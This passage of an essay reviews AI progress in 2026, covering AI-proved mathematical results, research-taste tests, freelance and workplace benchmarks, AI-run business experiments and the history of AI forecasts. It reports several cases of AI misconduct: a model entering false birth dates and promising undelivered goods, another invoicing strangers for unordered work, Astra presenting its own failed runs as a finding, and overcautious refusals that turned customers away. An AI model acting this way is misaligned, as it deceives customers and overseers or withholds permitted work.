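Also in October, Claude refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used to build a theory of which problems are hard. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −5, 1 and 4 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had barely improved on either method, and many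 researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The discovery has no practical use yet, because even for a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n².

Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger and his colleagues had stalled on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and one of the company's internal models proved it in 12 hours, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand.

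### One case: the minimum spanning tree

Suppose an electricity company wants to connect four towns, A, B, C and D. It could build a line from A to B for $1 million, B to C for $2 million, A to C for $3 million, C to D for $4 million or B to D for $5 million. The cheapest set of lines that connects every town is called the minimum spanning tree. A simple way to find it is to consider the lines from cheapest to most expensive and build each one unless its two ends are already connected. The company builds A–B and B–C, skips A–C because B already connects those towns, and builds C–D, for a total of $7 million.

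With m possible lines, sorting them by cost takes about m log m steps. Any method needs at least about m steps, because it has to look at every line. The open question was whether the problem can always be solved in linear time, meaning within a constant multiple of m steps.

Researchers had come extremely close to a method guaranteed to run in linear time. The best guaranteed method was slower than linear by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. They also had a linear-time method that relies on chance. It picks about half the lines at random, finds the cheapest tree among those, and uses that tree to rule out most of the other lines, because the most expensive line in a loop can't belong to the cheapest tree for the whole network. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe a linear-time way to check whether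 a given tree is the cheapest, which depends on the same kind of comparison. But an unlucky random choice leaves too many lines, and nobody knew how to match the method's speed without randomness.

On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which solves what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a huge open problem that had stood for decades. In a statement Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, on its high-effort settings, generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the problem.

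The model therefore did the part people usually regard as creative. But the researchers did not have to come up with the question, because their field had been asking it for decades and had already agreed on exactly what would count as an answer.

People contributed more in other cases. In *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), a researcher describes posing a new question about networks and proving the answer for those in which every point is linked to every other. GPT-6 Astra extended the proof to all networks. A conversation with a colleague also led the researcher to suspect that an existing method could lead to a new algorithm. Astra quickly worked out the first part and identified what was still missing.

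### What sceptics got wrong

A system that helped find a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis must be able to reason logically, not just imitate reasoning steps from its training data, since there was no proof to imitate. Mirzadeh and his co-authors suggested in 2024 that language models can only imitate such steps, which may have been true of the models they tested.

Several of the 2026 results went against expert opinion, which counts against another common belief, that language models can only repeat the prevailing opinion of the people who wrote their training data. One result contradicted the 3SUM assumption, which most specialists believed. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that he and Greg Kuperberg posed a question about building quantum operations in 2007, and that OpenAI's model proved the opposite of what most experts expected.

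These successes can also no longer plausibly be dismissed as flukes or the work of a single unusual model. On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Researchers had treated this conjecture, which dates from the late 1970s, as an easier step toward proving P ≠ NP, the most famous question in computer science.

According to Libertatea's *Modelul Astra de la OpenAI a rezolvat în premieră probleme matematice*, Gary Marcus called the August results amazing but overhyped, and other critics suspected that OpenAI had picked problems to suit its model. The October release answers much of this criticism, though OpenAI also picked the 4,000 problems in that release.

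### What the solved problems have in common

People had stated all these problems precisely before giving them to a model. Strominger chose his because physicists understood it well enough to pose it clearly. Aaronson writes that AI has put everyone who cares about "crisply-stated problems" in the position of his wife, who had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before OpenAI's model found one. Most problems in business or politics, and many in science, aren't stated this precisely.

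A computer can also check a proof, which helps both in training and afterwards, when a company can run many attempts and discard the failures. It is unclear how much OpenAI relied on discarding failed attempts. The company said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

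Repeated attempts can't fully explain how AI models solve open problems, because a random search would never find a long proof, however many times a computer ran it. The model must have a good sense of which steps are promising. But it may have developed that sense only where training could reward it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

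### Judging which research is worth doing

Two AI safety studies from Anthropic in August 2026 allow a fairly close comparison between research with a clear score and research without one.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These behaviours included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure was measurable, so the agents could try a method, look at the result and try again.

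*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for safety research, a task with no such feedback. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The standard error is about five percentage points, so the best model scored only about two standard errors above chance, and it was the best of several. It fell short of the human figure by more than three standard errors.

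Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November, and they did no better. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Astra also came up with the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm. If a single underlying ability governed both tasks, Astra's score on the test should have risen as its mathematics improved.

TASTE's main weakness is that its labels are opinions. If people match them only 77% of the time, some are probably wrong, and a model that disagrees with an expert may occasionally be right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead judges ideas against what researchers went on to do. AI agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the study compared with papers published in the field in 2026. The agents fell well short of that standard. They were reasonably good at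 finding the directions a field would take, but worse at turning a direction into a concrete approach.

To check whether the AI proposals that matched no human paper were brilliant ideas that everyone had overlooked, experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They rated the unmatched proposals lowest. They also thought AI proposals in general were less likely to succeed than the ideas in the papers. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because the ideas in published papers have usually held up in experiments, while nobody had tested the proposals. A better comparison would use proposals that researchers wrote before they began the work, including those that failed.

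The agents were weakest at concrete approaches, although AI has done very well at these in mathematics. This is probably because a model can test within hours whether a mathematical approach leads to a proof, while an agent writing a proposal has to predict whether an approach will work without trying it.

### Invention or search

One reading of the 2026 record is that AI can now invent. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is good evidence for this. The conjecture is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Proofs in this area depend on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy to reveal errors. Moshkovitz found that the model had invented a completely new code, unlike those she and her colleagues used. She also found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest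 challenge*, Oxford mathematician Keating's first impression is that the Riemann proof uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version.

The other reading is that AI has shown it can search very well through combinations of known ideas once someone has posed the problem. The 3SUM algorithm supports this reading, because Claude started with a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, built on an algebraic identity from 1981, and modified it to calculate only the entries needed. Reductions already published by other researchers then turned this into faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. Keating says that OpenAI's proof of the weaker Riemann result also drew on many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together.

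Quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen describes something similar in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, which discusses a proof that extends his own work. The proof uses techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know, plus a leap of intuition that is not explained in the model's account. Yuen wants to know why anyone would have thought of the approach and what else it could be used to prove.

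But much human invention also combines old ideas. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried approaches like Claude's, with other identities, and failed. If one of them had thought of using the 1981 identity, nobody would have called it mere search. AI therefore seems able to invent a method when someone gives it a precise goal.

The case for invention is much weaker for goals and concepts. Mathematicians call this part of their work theory building. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers. Until someone had the concept, nobody could subtract three from two. A good concept remains useful long after the problem that led to it. The new code in the Unique Games proof might turn out to be such a concept, but so far it has been useful only for the purpose the model made it for. AI companies have mostly given their models lists of existing problems, so the mathematical results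 are little evidence of whether the models could choose good problems themselves. TASTE and *IdeaTaste* test related judgements, and the results are poor.

A direct test would give AI systems and experts the same literature and ask each group for 100 new questions or definitions, with no list to draw on. The organisers would publish all 200 without saying who wrote which, then count how many from each group led to useful work by other people within two years. Suppose 30 of the experts' contributions did. If about 30 of the AI systems' contributions did too, that would show that the models can choose problems as well as solve them. If only five did, the difference would be far too large to explain by chance. ARC-AGI-4 is also meant to test invention, but its designers will set the tasks.

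The Riemann proof may provide an earlier clue. UCLA mathematician Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians were pretty sure the problem would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say whether it contains either, but Anthropic has used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, so they may be able to compare the two. If they find a concept in Claude's proof and go on to use it on their own problems, AI has already done some theory building. If they find only known tools in a new arrangement, the Riemann hypothesis needed less new mathematics than most of them thought.

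## AI at real work

The mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 came with exact statements, and a computer could often check the answers. Most paid work has neither exact statements nor answers that a computer can check. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that it isn't always clear at work which task needs doing. Tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real ones: none involves dealing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or carry a penalty for mistakes.

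The cost of mistakes can matter more than how often they happen. Suppose a person does a task correctly for $100, while an AI agent does it for $5 but gets it wrong one time in five. A colleague spends $30 worth of time checking each result, catches three errors out of four, and pays the person to redo those tasks. This brings the average cost to $50 per task, but the colleague still misses the errors in 5% of tasks. The average rises to $60 if each missed error costs $200 to fix later, and to $150 if each costs $2,000. The company saves money by using the agent only in the first case, although the agent would score 80% on a benchmark in both.

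### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do complete freelance jobs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's creators collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work, which typically took 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

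Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best current systems may well do better. Some of the increase came from better harnesses, which let the newer models use more than 30 professional applications and had a second agent criticise each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

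AI does much better on GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and others in the same occupation compared the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, but OpenAI reported that it matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 83%.

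Project length probably explains little of the difference. The freelance projects are longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on them does not fall as they get longer. The type of work seems to matter more. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a model can produce by writing text or code. The Remote Labor Index includes jewellery design, animation, architecture and audio, which often require skilled use of graphical software. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail.

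That project also shows why the judges have to be people. The Center calibrated an automated judge on older models, and its success rates for those models were about right. But it passed far too many projects by newer models. For GPT-5.5, it passed 17.9% of projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI judges are bad at this for the same reason that AI workers are bad at making the file. OpenAI also found that its automated grader for GDPval agrees with experts less often than experts agree with each other.

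Neither test includes much of what Lee describes. The Remote Labor Index left out projects that involve talking to the client, and GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions, so both tests are easier than a job where the worker has to find out what the client wants.

Epoch AI came closer to testing ordinary employment by giving models its own staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task, so meeting 65% of the criteria is not close to doing 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about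 the models it was testing.

In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the standard for employees. The two in the title had the two highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index. But Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the models will always seem to fail at everything, so the number of tasks removed is as informative as the scores on the rest.

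Some people who have used Astra for their own projects are much more positive. Latent.Space, a newsletter with early access, called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers" that can choose and train models and debug entire systems. This assessment may be compatible with Epoch's results. The newsletter's staff chose the projects, could steer the model as it worked, and could stop when they liked the result, whereas Epoch compared the finished work with a standard it had set for someone else.

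### Running a business

An AI running a business has to decide for itself what to do, and customers rather than graders judge the result. On December 5, 2026, the start-up Andon Labs published results from MMM-Bench ("Make Me a Million-Bench"), in which three frontier models each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website, email and a way to take payments. It could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The figures for individual businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show that all 15 lost money.

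| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent an average of only $65 on advertising each business, refused to accept websites' terms of service, and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Fable sold energy-code reports to builders and same-day funeral programmes to families. Neon was the most independent of the three, but it twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have.

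The ranking means little, because losses varied so much between businesses that the $113 gap between Astra and Fable has a standard error of about $88. Each of the three models would have done better by leaving its $1,000 in the bank.

Every business lost money, but this is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A new company usually pays for advertising before it has any reputation, and 77 hours is little time to earn that money back. No people ran businesses under the same rules, so we don't know how many would have made a profit. The only comparison with people is the share of advertisement clicks that led to a purchase, which was 1.7% for Fable and about 4% for typical businesses run by people. Many of those businesses presumably had customer reviews and months of practice.

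Even so, that comparison helps to explain why Fable lost money. It spent about $1,711 and brought in $698. At a 4% conversion rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, almost enough to cover its spending. The extra orders would have added some costs, though, and Andon Labs did not count the cost of computing. Fable could already build a shop, buy advertising and deliver an order, but it was worse at choosing or presenting something people wanted to buy.

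In a similar experiment, seven models were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours, with $300 each. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue from customers. The models sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam. When email providers blocked one model, it sent invoices to strangers for work they had never ordered. Most of the agents also put themselves to sleep for most of the run, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break, so a 72-hour run can contain far less than 72 hours of work.

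In a longer experiment in San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an AI manager called Luna, based on Claude, $100,000 and a shop with a three-year lease. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent of $7,500 a month accounts for $30,000 of this, and many new shops with human managers lose money too.

How Luna managed its staff is more informative than the loss. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. It posted one employee's salary where the others could see it, and offered another an advance through a payment account it didn't have. An employee said Luna forgets things and she has to "boss the boss". Few tests would have found these problems, because they arise only when a manager deals with the same people for months.

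### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have the most experience giving AI real work, and two have published figures on it. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data refute the popular charts of AI progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark trends were 41 and 33 times as long. He adds that the gap is widening, because the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted.

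OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's curve for success against task length to the two bands, assuming their tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

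The 80% row is an extrapolation from much longer tasks, but it agrees well with Naam's estimate. The 50% row shows faster growth, of 2.6 times in seven months. That means doubling about every five months, which isn't far from the 3.6 months that METR found on its own tasks. OpenAI's agents therefore became able to do many long tasks they couldn't do before, but they still failed a substantial share of short ones. Naam is right that dependable work is improving slowly, but his 80% threshold leaves out most of the growth.

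The level of Naam's figures also depends on how one measures a task's length. METR times people who are new to a project. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long a task would take a person, and a researcher who knows the codebase could be far quicker than METR's newcomers. Naam cites an estimate that this difference could be as large as tenfold, in which case a 16-minute task at OpenAI might count as well over two hours on METR's scale. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for a model from early 2026. He gets his factor of 33 by extrapolating to later models, which implies a horizon of about nine hours, so part of the gap comes from comparing the companies' data with a forecast.

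Some requests also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. If one request in ten is too vague for anyone to carry out, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, this would cut the measured 80% horizon by nearly two thirds but the 50% horizon by only about 30%. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools and says his conclusions barely change, but it is hard to know how large the adjustment should be.

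Nobody assigned the tasks at random, either. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them harder work, so the overall success rate can understate progress. Suppose agents improve from 40% to 70% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on difficult ones, while the share of difficult tasks rises from 20% to 70%. Their overall success rate rises from 34% to only 42%, but with the old mix it would have reached 62%. The rate could instead overstate progress if researchers learn which tasks agents can do and stop delegating the rest. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its reported gains, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

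Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work, which a single task length doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. The 29% fits METR's finding that its staff judged no AI-designed evaluation useful. But the 25% doesn't fit well with the theory that AI is good at whatever a computer can check, because code that runs models can be tested and timed. Working within a large and unfamiliar system may be a separate difficulty.

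AI often needs human help even on tasks it completes successfully. OpenAI reported in September that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the company's AI research. People were still involved in about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind.

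The 88% figure measures how often people still take part in a change, but not how much work they do. A programmer who corrects one line counts the same as one who designs the whole change. Suppose each of 100 changes used to take a person an hour, and 12 of them now take no human time. If the other 88 take ten minutes each, total human time falls from 100 hours to about 15. If they take 50 minutes each, it falls only to about 73. Readers could tell these cases apart if Google published the hours as well as the share.

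Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a company can hand a day's work to an AI agent and expect to use the result unchecked, but much weaker evidence against the idea that AI is speeding up research. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of labour if its failures are easy to spot, and METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled with agents that still needed supervision.

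### Productivity trials

Researchers can measure how much time AI saves by deciding at random which tasks people may use it for. METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

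That result is now out of date, because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the time horizons of the best public models have since grown about thirtyfold. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was clearly different from zero, and METR thought both probably understated the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI.

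This problem gets worse as AI gets better. Suppose a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time needed for half of them but makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer withholds the tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, it will show no benefit. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole teams to work with or without AI for several months, but few companies would agree to go without it.

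Later evidence comes mostly from surveys. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These sacrifices are large but hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

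Checking and correcting AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents cut the testing of some experimental tools from several days to one. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A trial that stops timing when an agent hands in its work will leave out the time people spend checking and correcting it.

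### What a weak result could mean

When an AI system does a job badly, someone who sees only the result can't tell whether the system lacks an ability that general AI needs or whether something easier to fix went wrong. We can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What would improve the result |
|---|---|
| Missing ability | A different model or training method |
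| Unreliability | Several attempts, with a good way to choose the best |
| Poor tools | A better harness around the same model |
| Missing background | The information an experienced colleague has |
| Restricted access | An account, a permission or proof of identity |
| Slow adoption | A decision to use AI for work it can already do |

Restricted access can make an AI's decision look like poor judgement. Mona, the AI manager of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, signed a three-year fixed-price contract for electricity without finding the cheapest supplier. Many Swedish suppliers require BankID, a digital proof of identity that an AI can't get, and Mona chose one that didn't, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026). A human manager without BankID might have signed the same contract.

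An AI that lacks background knowledge can easily seem to lack ability, because employees know much that nobody has written down. A useful test is to give the same instructions to a skilled person from outside the company. If the outsider also fails, the instructions were inadequate. If the outsider fails in the first week but succeeds in the tenth, while the AI makes the same mistakes in both, the AI probably lacks continual learning. Luna's forgetfulness could be a sign of this, or the harness's notes might have been poor. Running the shop with the same model and a better memory system would help show which.

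Repeated attempts can separate unreliability from a missing ability. If an agent completes a task in 5 out of 10 attempts, it has the necessary abilities but doesn't use them reliably. If it fails all 10, and also fails with better tools and full background information, a missing ability is much more likely. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether a system performs reliably, and he considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI. The distinction may hardly matter to an employer, but it is very important for judging obstacles, since companies have often made models more reliable without a new idea.

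One weak step can ruin a long job. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey compares this to the O-ring theory in economics, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a job has six steps, and an agent succeeds at five of them 98% of the time and at the other 40% of the time. The agent will complete the job 36% of the time. Perfecting the five good steps would raise this only to 40%, but giving the weak step to a person who always gets it right would raise it to 90%. Coey expects companies to reorganise jobs this way. If they do, AI could take over a large share of work while still lacking the ability the weak step needs, so wider use wouldn't show that an obstacle had been removed.

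Most projects in the Remote Labor Index failed even though the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, all the input files, a full set of applications and a powerful chip when the task needed one. That makes a lack of time or resources a less likely explanation. Weak visual design and clumsy use of software seem the best explanations, though more training may improve both. In MMM-Bench, by contrast, Astra's refusal to accept terms of service may reflect caution that OpenAI trained into it. Andon Labs could check by telling the model explicitly that it has authority to accept them.

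Slow adoption would explain why AI has affected economy-wide statistics less than its abilities would suggest, but it can't explain why AI fails a test where it has already been put to work. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record score for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A company may also have to change its contracts, insurance and computer systems first, which could take years.

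Employment figures are an especially late signal, and they are hard to interpret. Interest rates, earlier overhiring and the movement of work abroad all affect hiring. Companies may also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work soon, even if it can't yet. And successful automation can increase employment. If AI lets each translator do twice as much, and lower prices triple the demand for translation, the industry will need 50% more translators. A change in the number of translators' jobs, in either direction, would therefore not prove whether AI can translate.

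Small changes inside organisations provide earlier evidence. Epoch now uses AI to make some of the charts its staff used to make. At OpenAI, attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours where several teams helped researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Nobody lost a job in either case, so these changes would not appear in employment statistics. But in both cases people had handed a recurring piece of real work to AI and had not taken it back.

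## Forecasts, expert opinion and the history of surprises

When AI takes over a recurring piece of work or proves a famous theorem, someone still has to judge how much closer general AI is. People have made such judgements since the 1950s, and we now know the outcome of many of them. Some expected general AI to follow from a machine that did one thing well. Others said an obstacle would remain for a long time, and AI overcame it soon afterwards.

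### Breakthroughs that misled people

In July 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected such a machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious.

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold, t. No choice of weights and threshold makes it output yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight would have to be above t, so that either input alone gives a yes. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output should be no, so t can't be negative. But then two weights that are each above t add up to more than t, so the perceptron also outputs yes when both inputs are on.

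Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits of this kind in 1969, and many researchers lost interest in neural networks. That was an overreaction too, because a network with one more layer solves the problem easily, and today's language models have dozens of layers.

In 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* In *AGI Progress Report*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng quotes a video from that year in which IBM promised that the system would suit "all sorts of applications in the world". IBM tried to turn Watson into a medical adviser, with disappointing results, and sold much of its health business in 2022. Ng thinks people also read too much into AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had practised on millions of games with fixed rules and a clear winner, and few jobs can be practised that way.

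Driverless cars misled people in a different way. Five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race in 2005, and in 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. At the end of 2024, these cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Most driving is easy, but a car that handles 999 of every 1,000 miles will still fail about 13 times a year for someone who drives 13,000 miles.

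Watson and AlphaGo are imperfect comparisons for today's systems because each did one thing, whereas a single GPT-6 model can prove theorems, write software and play unfamiliar games. We know the system has some breadth, but we still have to guess whether it can do things nobody has tested. Ng's article may also have been too pessimistic. He wrote it when language models were known for shallow reasoning, and described the previous year's progress as one year of what might be a 50- or 100-year journey.

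### Obstacles that fell

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about future risks and technologies. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, while the experts gave it an 8.6% chance.

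Later statements about what AI couldn't do were no more accurate. Chollet's view in the table below comes from Voss (2026), *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*.

| Date | Statement or forecast | Overtaken |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI is very unlikely to reach Olympiad gold by 2025 (superforecasters) | July 2025 |
| 2024 | Language models are fundamentally limited on unfamiliar problems that need abstraction (Chollet) | December 2024, on the first ARC-AGI puzzles |
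| 2024 | Language models can't reason logically (Mirzadeh and co-authors) | By 2026, with proofs of open theorems |
| April 2025 | Reasoning models will produce few novel results (Sotala) | 2026, in mathematics |
| 2026 | Falling scores between ARC-AGI versions reveal fundamental limits (Vahdati and co-authors) | July 2026, for the first two versions |
| March 2026 | AI will need many more moves than people in ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize) | September 2026 |

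Mathematicians were surprised too. In the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Jonathan Keating says he never expected to see even the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

Most of these people had noticed a real failure in the models of their time, but they mistook it for a limit on later models. OpenAI's o3, which is still a language model, soon solved most of Chollet's puzzles.

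We can't use the table to estimate how often obstacles fall, because it contains only those that did. Marcus argued in 2022 that scaling would not solve AI's core problems, R&D World reports, and unreliability still spoils a lot of AI's work. Continual learning also remains unsolved. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, confidently predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer, but with less than four weeks of the year left, deployed models still don't build up skills on the job as employees do. In June 2025, Patel expected the problem to take more than a few years to solve, which fits the evidence better so far.

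A pessimistic forecast about the same period looks equally poor. Voss reports that Tim Dettmers, who studies efficient AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that AI progress would stall by 2027. Dettmers pointed out that one new generation of chips had tripled performance for 1.7 times the power, while the next improved performance only 2.5 times for a similar increase in power. Progress sped up the following year instead. Companies had sources of improvement besides chips, such as longer reinforcement learning and AI's help with research.

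### Why AI progress is uneven

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He argued that human perception and movement had improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so we do them without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and he thought we find it hard because we are bad at it.

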